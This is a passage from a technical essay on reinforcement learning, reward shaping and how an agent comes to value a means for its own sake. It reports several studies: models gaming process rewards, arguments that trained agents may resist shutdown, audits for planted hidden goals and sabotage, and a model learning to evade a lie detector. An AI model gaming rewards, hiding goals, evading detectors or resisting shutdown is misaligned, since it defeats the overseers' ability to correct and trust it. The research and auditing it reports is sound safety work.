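One method rewards each step by how much it raises the chance that a separate model, the prover, will finish the solution correctly. Rewarding changes in the learner's own chance of success would add nothing, because ordinary training already credits each step for them. A very strong prover doesn't help either, because it can succeed from almost any point. Suppose the prover gets four tries and succeeds if any of them is right. A step that raises its chance per try from 10% to 20% raises its overall chance from 34% to 59%. With 32 tries, the same step raises the overall chance only from 97% to almost 100%, so a good step gets hardly more reward than a useless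 one.

In tests with Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters, adding this reward improved accuracy by more than 7% over training on final answers alone, and the models learned about six times faster. The best prover for both sizes was a 2-billion-parameter model, which the learners soon outperformed.

When Setlur and colleagues rewarded each step by the prover's chance of solving the problem, instead of by how much the step changed that chance, the learner began every solution with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". In one example, it then gave the number of ways to choose 4 people from 25 as 104,005 (the correct answer is 12,650).

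This failure differs from that of the agent on the ladder. Setlur and colleagues credited each step only with its own score, not with the scores of later steps. All the steps a model could take from one point start with the same chance of success, so subtracting that chance doesn't change their ranking. In theory, rewarding the level of that chance after a step should therefore teach the same thing as rewarding the change in it, and they say a better solution with a higher reward did exist. In practice, training samples only a few steps at a time, so a large positive score strengthens a useless step before the model has found a better one.

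Because each step is credited only with its own change, the method also isn't strictly potential-based. In Ng and colleagues' form, a step that raises the chance of success by 0.2 leaves 0.2 less to gain later, and the two effects cancel. Setlur and colleagues drop that cancellation to encourage the model to explore, so a good step gets extra credit even in a failed solution. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

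Work from 2026 has a similar gap between the proof and the training method. *TACO* (2026) tests an agent's answer before and after it uses a tool and rewards the improvement. The paper cites the theorem but calls this a soundness argument, not a full guarantee, because it applies the reward to whole attempts and the test only approximates the true value. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a score for chains of reasoning as its potential and argues that the best policy is unchanged. But its extra rewards add up to the score of the finished answer, which is not 0, so they break the rule about endings. The theorem alone therefore can't show that the model gains nothing from reasoning that merely scores well.

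### Letting the worst step decide

Dividing the sum by the number of steps is an incomplete solution, though it may seem easier. *rePIRL* (2026) averages the step scores when it trains its process reward model, to limit this kind of exploitation. But a model can raise an average by repeating its best step. When Gao and colleagues tested artificial solutions full of repetition, these sometimes still ranked above the real solution after adjusting for length.

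*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) uses the lowest step score instead of the sum. If four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, the sum is 2.9, and two more steps scoring 0.9 would raise it to 4.7, but the minimum would stay at 0.2. Training then attributes the low score to the worst step and the steps that led to it, and gives the later steps no credit.

The scorer learned from human labels of correct steps, so it wasn't estimating the chance of success. But it scored steps that set out a plan higher than steps that did the calculation, so summing its scores taught the model to plan without solving anything. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on the sum, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model's average over five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 to around 30. Training on the lowest step score instead raised the average to 49.3. Training on checked answers alone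 raised it to 48.3, but took about three times as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on one of the benchmarks.

Using the minimum step score delayed the exploitation but didn't end it. Around step 270, the model trained only on process scores began to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the scorer, which processes text from left to right and so can't take into account that no solution will follow. Using the minimum probably doesn't help, because another step can lower it but never raise it, which gives the model no incentive to continue.

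Checking the final answer for a tenth of the problems prevented this and gave the best average, 53.3. But in one run, another model trained with doubled process rewards began to write long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. The checker marked them correct, and training collapsed within five steps.

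## How to tell whether a system values a means for its own sake

An agent that fetches the key and opens the chest every time may value the chest, the key or both. It gets the same score in each case, so good performance isn't evidence of which it values.

### Goals that fit the same training

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) defines the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the trained agent's actions are the best available in the situations it met in training. For CoinRun, where the coin was always at the end of the level during training, the set includes functions that reward reaching the coin and functions that reward reaching the end.

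Many reward functions fit the agent's behaviour in the room with the key and the chest. Suppose opening the chest gives a reward of 1 and picking up the key gives some other amount, once. With a discount of 0.9, fetching the key and then opening the chest is the best plan for any key reward above −0.9. The agent would behave identically whether the key brought a reward of 100, nothing or a small penalty, and more training in the same room wouldn't rule out any of these. Welding the chest shut would help tell them apart, because the agent should then fetch the key only if the key brings a reward of its own.

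Rewards for situations that never came up in training are even less constrained, since a reward function can give those situations any reward and still be compatible with the training data. Krakovna and Kramar apply this to shutdown. Suppose that in a new situation the agent can shut down or carry on, and that carrying on leads to n states it can keep returning to. For any compatible reward function that favours shutdown, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for any one of those n states gives another compatible function, which favours carrying on. Carrying on is therefore best for at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible reward functions, or 90% if n is 9.

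Predicting what a trained agent will do also requires assuming that training picks a goal from the set at random, that the agent is far-sighted, and that it can't return to any situation it was trained in. The assumption of random choice is doubtful because training probably favours functions that are simple for a network. The proof is better evidence that training doesn't determine the agent's goal than that the agent will resist shutdown.

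### Breaking the link

The most direct test is to break the link between the means and the end and see whether the agent still pursues the means. The experiments with surplus keys, devalued food and useless shortcuts all did something like this, but each left other explanations open. A stricter version for the room could go as follows:

1. Train the agent while the key still opens the chest.
2. Teach it what a weld means in rooms where it starts with the key in hand, so that it learns to ignore welded chests but never learns to leave keys alone.
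3. Freeze its weights, put the key back on the floor and weld the chest shut.
4. Offer a coin as an alternative, and vary the coin's reward.
5. Put the key somewhere the agent can reach only by combining skills it has never used to get a key.
6. Run the same tests on an agent that learned in rooms where keys opened nothing.

The second step is meant to ensure that the agent knows the link is broken. An agent that had never seen a weld might fetch the key out of ignorance, but if it had often seen keys next to welded chests, it would have learned to leave the key. An experimenter can also ask a language model whether the key will open the chest, though a correct answer doesn't guarantee that the model uses this information when it acts.

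An agent that gives up nothing by fetching the key may fetch it for almost no reason, so the test offers a coin as an alternative. If the coin takes two steps to collect, an agent with correct estimates takes it however small the reward, whereas an agent that still values fetching the key at 0.9 takes it only once the reward exceeds 1. The coin reward at which an agent switches from the key to the coin measures how much it values the key.

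The fifth step tests for planning, since an agent with only a habit of walking to any key in view would have no reason to push a block aside to reach one. The last step includes a comparison with an untrained agent because agents might pick up keys that are bright or lie in the way, even if keys had never led to reward.

This protocol is hardest to apply to the most important means, such as money and computing power, because they nearly always have some other use. It is easier to make a key useless, but even in the room, an agent might sensibly keep the key in case somebody removes the weld, so the experimenter has to rule out that motive. Language models also often recognise tests and may behave differently in them.

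### Reading a game agent's critic

If an agent has a critic, researchers can also examine its value estimates directly. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) did this for an agent trained on CoinRun for about 2 billion steps. The agent is rewarded only for getting the coin, so the critic's estimate is roughly the chance that the agent will finish the level. The researchers used attribution, which divides an estimate among the features that contributed to it, and matched those features to objects on the screen. Coins usually raised the estimate, while buzzsaws and enemies usually lowered it. At one point the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single frame because the network misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin.

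They checked the method by editing the network. Removing the feature that detected buzzsaws raised the share of levels the agent lost to buzzsaws from 0.37% to 12.76% and had no measurable effect on its other failures.

Every level ended with both a coin and a long wall, so attribution to the coin did not establish that this critic valued it. Hilton and colleagues warned that a network could divide the credit between the two in many ways. If seeing the end of the level should raise the estimate by 2%, the network could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. When Koch and colleagues later ran the same published agent in levels with the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored the coin unless it happened to run into it. Attribution shows what affects the estimate in the levels the experimenter supplies, so those levels have to separate the means from the end.

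Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, came closer to testing whether an agent still values a means that can no longer serve its end. Their agent played Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which it needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond. They took 3,483 moments just before the agent collected its first diamond and made four versions of each, in which the agent had both the pickaxe and the diamond, only one of them, or neither. The critic's value estimate was highest with both present in 95.61% of cases. In a similar test with iron, which requires a stone pickaxe, the figure was 87.67%.

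So this critic had learned that the pickaxe and the diamond are worth more together, whereas the key-counting critic fails to learn this about keys and chests. The test doesn't show that the pickaxe lost all its value when the diamond disappeared. The pickaxe should keep some value, since there might be another diamond out of view.

Owning more things usually lowered this critic's estimates. Each achievement in Crafter gives its main reward only once, so a full inventory is a sign that few rewards are left. Naderi and colleagues found that replacing an agent's early inventory with its late one from the same episode lowered the estimate for both the early and the late scene in 89.1% of episodes. This effect can hide the value of a means. For example, the critic typically gave a scene with stone a lower estimate if the agent had the wooden pickaxe needed to mine it.

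A critic may also respond too little to any change. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) reports that critics for language-model reasoning often barely change their estimates from one step to the next, even when the real chance of success changes sharply. The same flattening occurred in a simple maze game and got worse as the maze grew. If such a critic kept its estimate for the key after the weld, the cause might be this general insensitivity rather than a value placed on the key itself. A fair test would include an equally important change unrelated to the key.

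Some researchers design the value estimate so that people can read it. Kim, Jang and Han (2025), in *VRAIL*, fitted a simple formula to the features of a taxi game, and the formula gave a high score to having the passenger aboard. Having the passenger aboard is a means of delivering them, so the high score is correct. A readable value estimate can therefore show which means the system values, but somebody still has to check whether the score falls when the means stops being useful.

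### Looking inside language models and reward models

A language model in use usually has no critic to examine, but it may contain something similar. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a small network, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer would be correct. The probe worked about as well when they limited it to under 1% of the neurons in a layer.

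Xu and colleagues then switched off the top 1% of these "value neurons" in one layer at a time. Accuracy on a maths benchmark fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across four layers, while switching off the same number of random neurons left it at 74.6%. Factual recall, which they tested in one of those layers, changed little. They call this evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons may simply be ones with unusually large activity.

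Even if the result holds up, the probe measures a forecast of success. A model could accurately forecast that more computing power would help it finish a task without valuing computing power, or it could value computing power without this showing in the forecast. The method would be more useful here if researchers made a means useless and tracked the forecast as they did so, which Xu and colleagues didn't do.

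Researchers often study reward models with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity into features that people can try to label. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds one into the reward model, so that developers can trace each score to a small number of features. *SAFER* (2025) looks for the features that differ most between preferred and rejected replies, and uses GPT-4o to judge which of them relate to safety. With these methods, a developer might find that a reward model scores replies higher for asking a clarifying question. That wouldn't show whether people liked the question for itself or for the better answer it would lead to.

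The labels also need checking. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) found one feature that responds to mathematical symbols and another that seems to respond to words such as "think" and "remember", but does not claim that either causes good reasoning. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) found that existing methods often picked up irrelevant changes in a reward model's output, and suggested that reward models may need different methods from those used for policies.

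### Comparing reward functions

If developers have a reward function they trust, they can measure how far another one is from it. Subtracting one from the other isn't enough, because potential-based shaping can change nearly every reward without changing the best policy, while a small reward for a means can reverse that policy.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, remove shaping before they compare. Their measure is called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first puts each reward function into a standard form, in which the reward for a step from state s to state s′ becomes

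reward for the step + γ × average reward for leaving s′ − average reward for leaving s − γ × average reward overall

EPIC takes the averages over randomly chosen actions and next states. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen sample of steps. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which ranges from 0 to 1.

Shaping cancels because the second term of the formula includes the discounted amount that shaping subtracts when the agent leaves s′, which exactly offsets what it added on arrival. The score of s cancels in the same way. If the reward is a fixed amount for each step spent in a state, nothing is subtracted when the agent leaves. The standard form is then γ times the difference between the reward in s′ and the average, so a reward for being at the means still counts.

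In a small grid, EPIC correctly gave a distance of 0 between a reward for reaching the goal and a shaped version that looked quite different. It gave a distance of 0.27 between two reward functions that favour the same route on a normal floor but different routes on a slippery one. Anyone who only watched trained agents on the normal floor would have missed that difference.

EPIC doesn't consider what the agent can actually do, but *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) does. To compare two reward functions, one version of its measure replaces each action's reward with how much better or worse the action is than choosing at random, assuming random choices afterwards. It then scales the two results to the same size and measures the distance between them, which is at most 2. The distance is 0 exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

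Marklund and colleagues' three-state example shows why this matters. The table uses the earlier numbers (a reward of 20 at the terminal goal and an average of 15 steps to leave the common state) with a discount factor of 0.99. EPIC weights the three states equally.

| Reward function compared with the true one | EPIC distance | STARC distance | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward plus potential-based shaping | 0 | 0 | Go round |
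| 5% value mixed in (β = 0.05) | 0.02 | 0.28 | Go round |
| β = 0.10 | 0.04 | 1.12 | Go round |
| β = 0.15 | 0.06 | 1.74 | Stay at the means |
| Value function alone (β = 1) | 0.47 | 1.96 | Stay at the means |

Neither measure flags harmless shaping. But EPIC assigns a distance of only 0.06 to a reward function that ranks the worst policy best, because the large reward at the terminal goal dominates the correlation. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much an agent can lose, but with a discount of 0.99 the limit is at least 1,600 times the distance multiplied by the typical size of the reward, so a distance of 0.06 rules out nothing here. The STARC distance is already large at β = 0.10, when the best policy is still correct, because the reward function at that β wrongly ranks staying at the means above waiting in the common state.

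Skalse and colleagues found a smaller advantage in randomly generated problems. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions, their measure had a correlation of 0.856 with the loss from optimising the wrong one, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. In a simulated robot arm, where they had to estimate distances from samples, they got about 0.90 for a reward that was only shaped, whose true distance is 0, and 1.26 for a reward that also drew the arm to a second target. The estimates ranked the two rewards correctly, but a developer who saw only the first might reject a harmless reward function.

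Another weakness of EPIC is that its result depends on the sample of steps used. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward function called Mirage to exploit this. Mirage matches the true reward except near one rarely visited spot, where it gives more reward than the goal does. The EPIC distance between Mirage and the true reward was 0.00005 on steps from an expert, but 0.397 on a mixture of expert and random steps. Agents trained on Mirage did very badly. Very broad samples cause a different problem. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC evaluates a learned reward function on steps unlike those it was trained on, where its scores may be inaccurate.

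Outside benchmarks, developers rarely have a trusted reward function to compare against. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing reward models trained with different methods or data, and placing more trust in large groups of models that agree. That could mislead here, because reward models fitted to people's choices may all mix value into their estimates of reward. Comparing reward functions also can't detect a critic with outdated value estimates, since the reward function that trained it may be correct.

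### Audits for planted goals

Auditors of language models start with less information. They try to find out what unwanted goal, if any, a model has. To measure how well auditing works, researchers give a model a goal and see whether auditors who haven't been told the goal can identify it.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents that described it. Further training taught them not to confess. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

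The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation and 58.0% with the best tool, which used another model to write many openings for the audited model to continue as plain text. Tools for examining the model's internals helped less overall, though they sometimes made a large difference. A sparse autoencoder raised success from 1 of 16 runs to 8 of 16 for one group of models that opposed AI regulation. In other cases, the investigator saw relevant features but didn't guess what they meant.

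The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3% for models that were trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing, and 22.2% for models that were trained on conversations and given the stronger version. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention an earlier exercise in which three of four human teams found a hidden objective.

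A high rate of catching saboteurs means little if auditors also flag benign models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two benign ones. Five models is a small sample, and the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

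Anthropic already uses such tools on models with no planted goal. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes automated auditors that uncovered a planted goal and now help audit models such as Claude 4. But success rates on planted goals may not carry over to unplanted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the narrow training used to plant a goal changes a small, readable part of a model, so goals that emerge more diffusely could be harder to find. Without a planted goal, researchers also have no known answer that would show what the auditors missed.

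None of the 14 behaviours in AuditBench was a means that had become an end through reward. The closest is probably a secret desire for users to become emotionally attached to the model. An auditor who noticed this in a real model would still have to ask whether the model wanted attachment for its own sake or as a way to keep users coming back, and the audits aren't scored on that distinction.

### An estimate, a habit or an end

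While the chest works, an agent might fetch the key because it has stored a correct estimate of what the key leads to, because it has a habit of picking up keys, or because it values keys for their own sake. No method yet reliably distinguishes these three explanations.

Reading an agent's critic can't show whether the agent values a key for its own sake or the critic has only stored an estimate of the reward the key leads to, because the key may have the same score in both cases. Testing the agent after the key stops leading to reward doesn't necessarily help. If nothing updates the stored estimate, an agent that relies on it will still give up a coin for the key, and may make new plans to get one. Further learning could separate the two cases, since wasted trips lower a stored estimate, whereas a key that brings reward of its own keeps its value. But many deployed models have frozen weights,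 and for them the difference may lie only in how they would respond to more training.

Habits should be easier to rule out, by seeing whether the agent finds a new way to get the key, but it is hard to decide what counts as new. New routes weren't enough to rule out habit in the maze agents, and a language model's training data describes so many ways of getting money or computing power that an experimenter would struggle to find one it didn't cover.

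## Training and design methods that keep a means tied to its end

Developers can train an agent in ways that make it less likely to value the key for its own sake, even if nobody can tell whether the trained agent does. Potential-based shaping and fitting reward and value jointly are meant to keep means out of the reward function. Most other proposals concern what the agent learns from its reward, and some of them make things worse if the reward is wrong.

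### Rooms where the key is useless

The obvious remedy for a critic that counts keys is to add training rooms where some keys are useless. The proportion of altered levels an agent needs varies a lot. In the earlier experiments, changing 2% of levels made a large difference in CoinRun, but ordinary training on keys and chests needed about 10%.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues needed fewer unusual levels when the training process searched for levels where the agent had high regret. Regret is the reward the best policy would collect in a level minus the reward the agent collects. In one of their mazes, a 1% share of unusual levels was enough for all the regret-based methods they tried.

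Regret is a better criterion than low reward for choosing training rooms. Suppose the chest is welded shut and the room has nothing else in it. Every agent gets 0 there, so a process that selects for low reward might keep choosing this room and teach the agent nothing. The agent's regret is also 0, because no policy could do better. If the room also has a coin worth 0.45 from the start, an agent that spends the episode on the key has a regret of 0.45, and a process that selects for high regret will keep choosing this room until the agent goes for the coin.

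Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this works if training is nearly perfect. Ordinary training can leave an agent pursuing keys everywhere if surplus keys are rare enough. But if training comes within 0.01 of the lowest possible worst-case regret, on a scale where total reward in a level runs from 0 to 1, the agent loses at most 0.01 on average in any mix of the available levels. This assumes that the agent can see everything relevant about the level. Real methods don't get that close, and their agents sometimes still pursued the wrong goal, though the more advanced methods reduced how often this happened.

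The designer doesn't have to know in advance which wrong goal the agent might learn, but does need a simulator that can produce levels where the wrong goal and the intended one lead to different behaviour, and a reward that is correct in those levels. Such levels are hard to produce when the wrong goal is acquiring money or computing power, because these are nearly always useful. Varied training also can't fix a reward function that itself rewards collecting keys, because the agent would learn to collect them even in levels where they are useless.

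### Sculpting desires too little or too much

Varied training can't anticipate every change, so a developer might also let the critic keep learning after deployment. This corrects stale estimates, since each wasted trip to the key lowers the key's estimated value. But the critic's estimates will come to fit its reward function even if that function is flawed. Suppose an agent in the three-state example starts with the right values but keeps learning from a reward function with 15% of the value function mixed in. It will learn to stay at the means, because that policy now collects the most reward.

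Byrnes describes this dilemma in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. In the brain-like AI he imagines, one learning process updates beliefs and another updates desires. Hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes only a person's beliefs, but enjoying a new activity also makes them want to do it again. The process that updates desires makes them fit the reward function more and more closely, including the parts the programmers got wrong. For example, an AI rewarded for positive human feedback might kidnap people's families to extort positive feedback from them.

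Byrnes thinks stopping these updates after a fixed time is too crude. Early stopping helps in ordinary machine learning if a program learns the true pattern before the noise, but an AI may learn the wrong desire first. Byrnes expects the AI to learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", because people's annoyance is directly connected to getting caught.

Byrnes therefore considers ways to block only some updates. Programmers could find a concept such as "human flourishing" inside the AI, make it a very strong desire, and then keep it from fading and keep any other desire from becoming as strong. An AI could also protect its own desires by avoiding certain experiences, as Byrnes avoids cigarettes so he doesn't become addicted. This protection is good if the desires are good, but otherwise it prevents their correction. A third example comes from Byrnes's theory of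 human compassion, in which the brain learns to recognise other people from direct contact with them but doesn't unlearn this when they are absent. Most people therefore don't gradually learn to betray absent friends, even when betrayal would benefit them.

Blocking updates has its own dangers. The desires an AI ends up with may depend on accidents of what it learned first. Byrnes worries more that new technology will create situations in which the usual associations of a concept like "human flourishing" conflict. A person can think about the new case and consult their own social instincts, but an AI without those instincts might form a preference almost at random.

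Byrnes notes in a footnote that an agent that plans ahead can find a useful step without updating its desires, but that storing a desire for the step saves it from repeating the same planning. Byrnes suggests that if an AI needs such updates to be capable, its designers can probably keep the resulting desires too weak to outweigh the ones that matter for alignment. In the room example, designers would let the agent store a score for the key but cap it below the score of any real end. Nobody has shown how to do this in a trained network, and a low cap would also make the agent ignore the key when it was needed, unless planning compensated for the low score.

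Readers mostly questioned the claim about unfamiliar situations. One pointed out that models like Claude Opus already reason well about fairly unfamiliar cases, using moral intuitions from human text and training. This reader thought much of morality comes from culture and reasoning, and preferred Claude's morality to a random person's. Byrnes accepted that today's language models are "basically fine", mainly because they imitate people, but expected imitation to matter less as reinforcement learning grows or a new kind of AI replaces these models. Another reader guessed that Claude 4 Opus would agree with Byrnes's moral judgments, after a day's reflection, more closely than most people would.

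A third reader objected that the words "over" and "under" suggest a safe middle, when an AI can have both problems at once. In the example with the key, an agent could have an outdated score for the key, which needs more updating, and a reward function that mistakenly rewards coins, which makes more updating harmful. Byrnes offers the dilemma as a way of looking at the problem and doesn't propose a solution.

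### Letting the agent's present values screen what it learns

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, block updates selectively in working agents. Their method (MCVL for short) uses what the agent values now to decide which experiences it may learn from. The agent first trains on a set of experiences in which nobody exploits the reward, and from these it learns a critic and a reward model that predicts the reward for each step. From then on, each new experience goes through the following check:

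1. If the reward is close to the reward model's prediction, the program adds the experience to the store that training draws on.
2. Otherwise, it makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without.
3. It tries out the two resulting policies and scores them by the rewards that the original reward model predicts, plus the original critic's estimate for the last state. Both stay frozen during the comparison.
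4. If the copy that learned from the new experience scores at least as well as the other, the program keeps the experience. If not, it discards the experience and restarts the episode.

In one test, the agent should move a box upwards by stepping on arrows. The full version of the task adds a cell at the bottom that gives a false reward of 5, which an ordinary agent collects over and over by moving the box down. With MCVL, the copy that learns from the false reward also spends its time moving the box down. The frozen reward model gives this behaviour a low score, so the program discards the experience. In a version where collecting the false reward didn't interfere with moving the box up, MCVL accepted every experience.

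Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four grid tasks and three simulated robots, with ten runs of each. In all seven, it performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, while the ordinary agents exploited the false rewards. In the box task, 300 steps of safe training were enough for every run to succeed, but without any, MCVL did no better than ordinary training.

The copies must be trained for long enough, because comparing the agent before and after a single update didn't reliably prevent exploitation. The policy changes only after the critic has begun to rate the new behaviour above the old, and by then the reward model also gives it a high score. But these longer forecasts take a lot of computation. In two of the grid tasks, each check took 10,000 training updates, and training the simulated robots took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as usual.

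A method that takes much less computation did nearly as well. Opryshko and colleagues froze the reward model after the safe training and let the agent learn from its predictions, without checking anything. This agent matched the one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. In one of the other two, a grid with a supervisor who is sometimes absent, the agent's performance collapsed while MCVL's held up. They don't consider the comparison fair in the last task, because MCVL had help there from a model of how the world really works. Most of the protection seems to come from having a good reward model early on, and the check matters most when that model has gaps.

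### Would the check protect a fault?

The formal guarantee depends on how accurate the frozen score is. If the score is never off by more than ε, accepting an experience can make the forecast policy worse by at most 2ε, and the program never rejects an experience that would improve the policy by more than 2ε. But value leakage is an error in the agent's evaluation, so the guarantee is weakest when leakage is present, which is when we need it.

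Suppose first that only the critic is wrong, and it still assigns a value of 1 to holding the key after somebody has welded the chest shut. In most of the grid tasks, MCVL tested each policy for 30 steps with a discount of 0.95, so the critic's final estimate was multiplied by 0.95³⁰, or about 0.21. A policy that just held the key would score 0.21, while one that collected a coin worth 0.5 on the second step would score about 0.48 and win despite the critic's error. If the trial lasted only three steps, holding the key would score 0.86 and win. Opryshko and colleagues saw something like this in early tests, where short trials favoured a policy that stood still over one that first had to cross several low-reward states, and they solved the problem with longer trials.

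A fault in the reward model is much harder to correct. Suppose the model predicts a reward of 1 for trying the chest, whether or not it is welded shut. The agent tries the welded chest and gets nothing, so the program trains two copies. The one that learns from the failure goes for the coin and scores 0.48. The other keeps trying the chest and scores at least 0.95, because the frozen reward model still predicts a reward for doing so. The program therefore discards the failed attempt. Since the reward model learns only from experiences that pass this check, its error is never corrected.

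This example is mine and not one of their experiments, but Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge the general problem. They write that a badly calibrated starting point can entrench bad preferences, and that a reward model which had learned to value the boosts in the boat-racing game would not stop an agent from chasing them. MCVL can preserve a good evaluation, but it cannot distinguish a false reward from an accurate one that is lower than the agent expected. In both cases it keeps the agent's existing values.

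The check also became less reliable when the surroundings changed. When the number of supervisors in one grid rose from one to ten, which changed only how the grid looked, the networks mispredicted rewards and missed some of the exploits.

### Rewarding the motive instead of the act

None of these methods helps much if the right motive and the wrong one lead to the same behaviour throughout training, as they did for the two agents that rented a second server. Turner proposes making the reward depend partly on the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs. If the two motives produce different activations, training could strengthen only the right one. This method targets the route that needs no critic, where reward directly reinforces the habit of seeking power.

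Turner proposed the idea without testing it. The closest experiment I know of is on lying. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used a detector that reads a model's activations to help decide which of the model's replies to prefer in training. In some settings the model learned to evade the detector and gave deceptive replies more than 85% of the time. The model became honest if the detector caught enough lies or if training kept the model close enough to its starting point. Training on a fixed set of replies, which gave the model less chance to find ways around the detector, kept the deception rate below 25%.

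The main objection to rewarding a certain pattern of activations is that training may change the pattern without changing the motive. The developer then also can't use the detector as an independent check, because the model has learned to satisfy it. Keeping a second detector out of training would help, as long as what the model learned to do to satisfy the first didn't also fool the second.

Building the detector may be harder still. A lie detector can be trained on examples of true and false statements, which are easy to collect, but a detector for an attachment to computing power would need models known to have that attachment and models known to lack it. Researchers could plant the attachment in some models, but, as with the audits, a method that works on planted goals may not work on others.

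### Subgoals that are only beliefs

The remaining proposal is to design the agent so that a means has no value apart from its end. Yudkowsky calls this a "cleanly causal" goal system in the 2001 design where he also described subgoal stomp. The system contains only decisions, supergoals and beliefs. A subgoal is a belief that one event leads to another, and calling it desirable means only that the system expects it to lead to a supergoal. Yudkowsky says programmers should never turn one of their own subgoals into a supergoal for the AI. If they want it to improve itself, they should give it their reason, which is that a more capable friendly AI could help people more.

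In an example from Yudkowsky, an AI assigns a value of 100 to causing a loud noise. During a storm, it observes that noise follows flashes of light, and it becomes 80% confident that flashes cause noise. If they do, a flash should produce a noise 95% of the time. The AI can make a flash with its monitor, which subtracts 1 from the value it gets.

| | Confidence that flashes cause noise | Net worth of flashing the monitor |
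|---|---|---|
| Before trying | 80% | 74 |
| After one flash with no noise | 17% | 15 |
| After two | 1% | −0.1 |

Yudkowsky's AI gives up after two attempts, while the agent with the stale critic made seven useless trips for the key. The critic lowers its estimate by a tenth after each trip because its learning rate is fixed. The AI loses most of its confidence after one silent flash, because silence is strong evidence against a theory that predicted noise 95% of the time. The noise is still worth 100, so the AI can look for another way to make it.

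A system that reasons about causes can handle exceptions that a chain of stored values may miss. For example, most keys might open chests and most open chests might contain a reward, but the keys from one drawer open only empty chests. A critic that gives every open chest the same score will pass value back to those keys. The causal system can represent the exception and give those keys no value.

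Yudkowsky accepts that real systems need stored subgoals because their computing power is limited. He describes these subgoals as cached steps between decisions and supergoals. Some useful rules seem to go against the goal in individual cases. People who always leave for the airport 30 minutes early usually waste the time, but the habit is worthwhile over many trips because missing a flight is so expensive. As a safeguard, Yudkowsky proposes recording where each shortcut came from, so that the system can cancel it when the reason for it no longer holds.

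In *The self-organization of goals*, a chapter on the reasoning system NARS, Pei Wang rejects keeping a derived goal tied to the goal it came from. NARS processes the derived goal independently, so a means can outlive its end or even work against it, which Wang calls "goal alienation". NARS has some protection against rash action. A newly derived goal first adjusts a score for how desirable an event is, given all the goals considered so far, and the system pursues only events with high scores. It also drops low-priority goals when resources run short. But neither mechanism checks whether the original reason for a goal still applies.

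Wang gives two reasons for this design: an agent with limited time and memory can't keep track of where all its goals came from, and a derived goal may be worth keeping after its parent goal has gone, because other goals may need it or the parent may return. Wang also concludes that to ban alienation would be "to ban intelligence all together", because alienation gives people art, music, games and many of their greatest achievements.

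The arguments don't fully support the conclusion. They show that an agent lacks the resources to check every subgoal all the time, which Yudkowsky accepts, but they don't rule out keeping a record for the few subgoals that would do most damage if the agent came to pursue them for their own sake, such as acquiring money or staying in operation. A key that might be useful later is also worth keeping as a means, with a value that depends on how likely that use is. People are glad to have their attachments to art and games, but a developer may not be glad if an AI acquires attachments of its own. Wang does recognise that control is difficult, and argues that designers must look after an AI's experience as well as its original goals.

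Yudkowsky did not mean his design for neural networks, and an ordinary critic is almost the opposite of it, since it stores a number for the key with no record of the reason. An agent that plans with a separate world model and a fixed reward for the end comes closer, but it can look only a few steps ahead before it has to rely on a critic's stored values. Byrnes expects beliefs and desires to be separate parts of a future AI, whereas the AI safety researcher John Wentworth expects one large learned structure that contains both. If Wentworth is right, a developer couldn't separate them just by designing the program with a part for each.

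A language model can write down its goals and the reason for each, and a developer could require it to check the reasons before acting. This would provide the record that Yudkowsky wants, but the record could be inaccurate. The model might rent a server because of a habit learned in training and then write a plausible reason for it.

### What a means loses when it becomes an end

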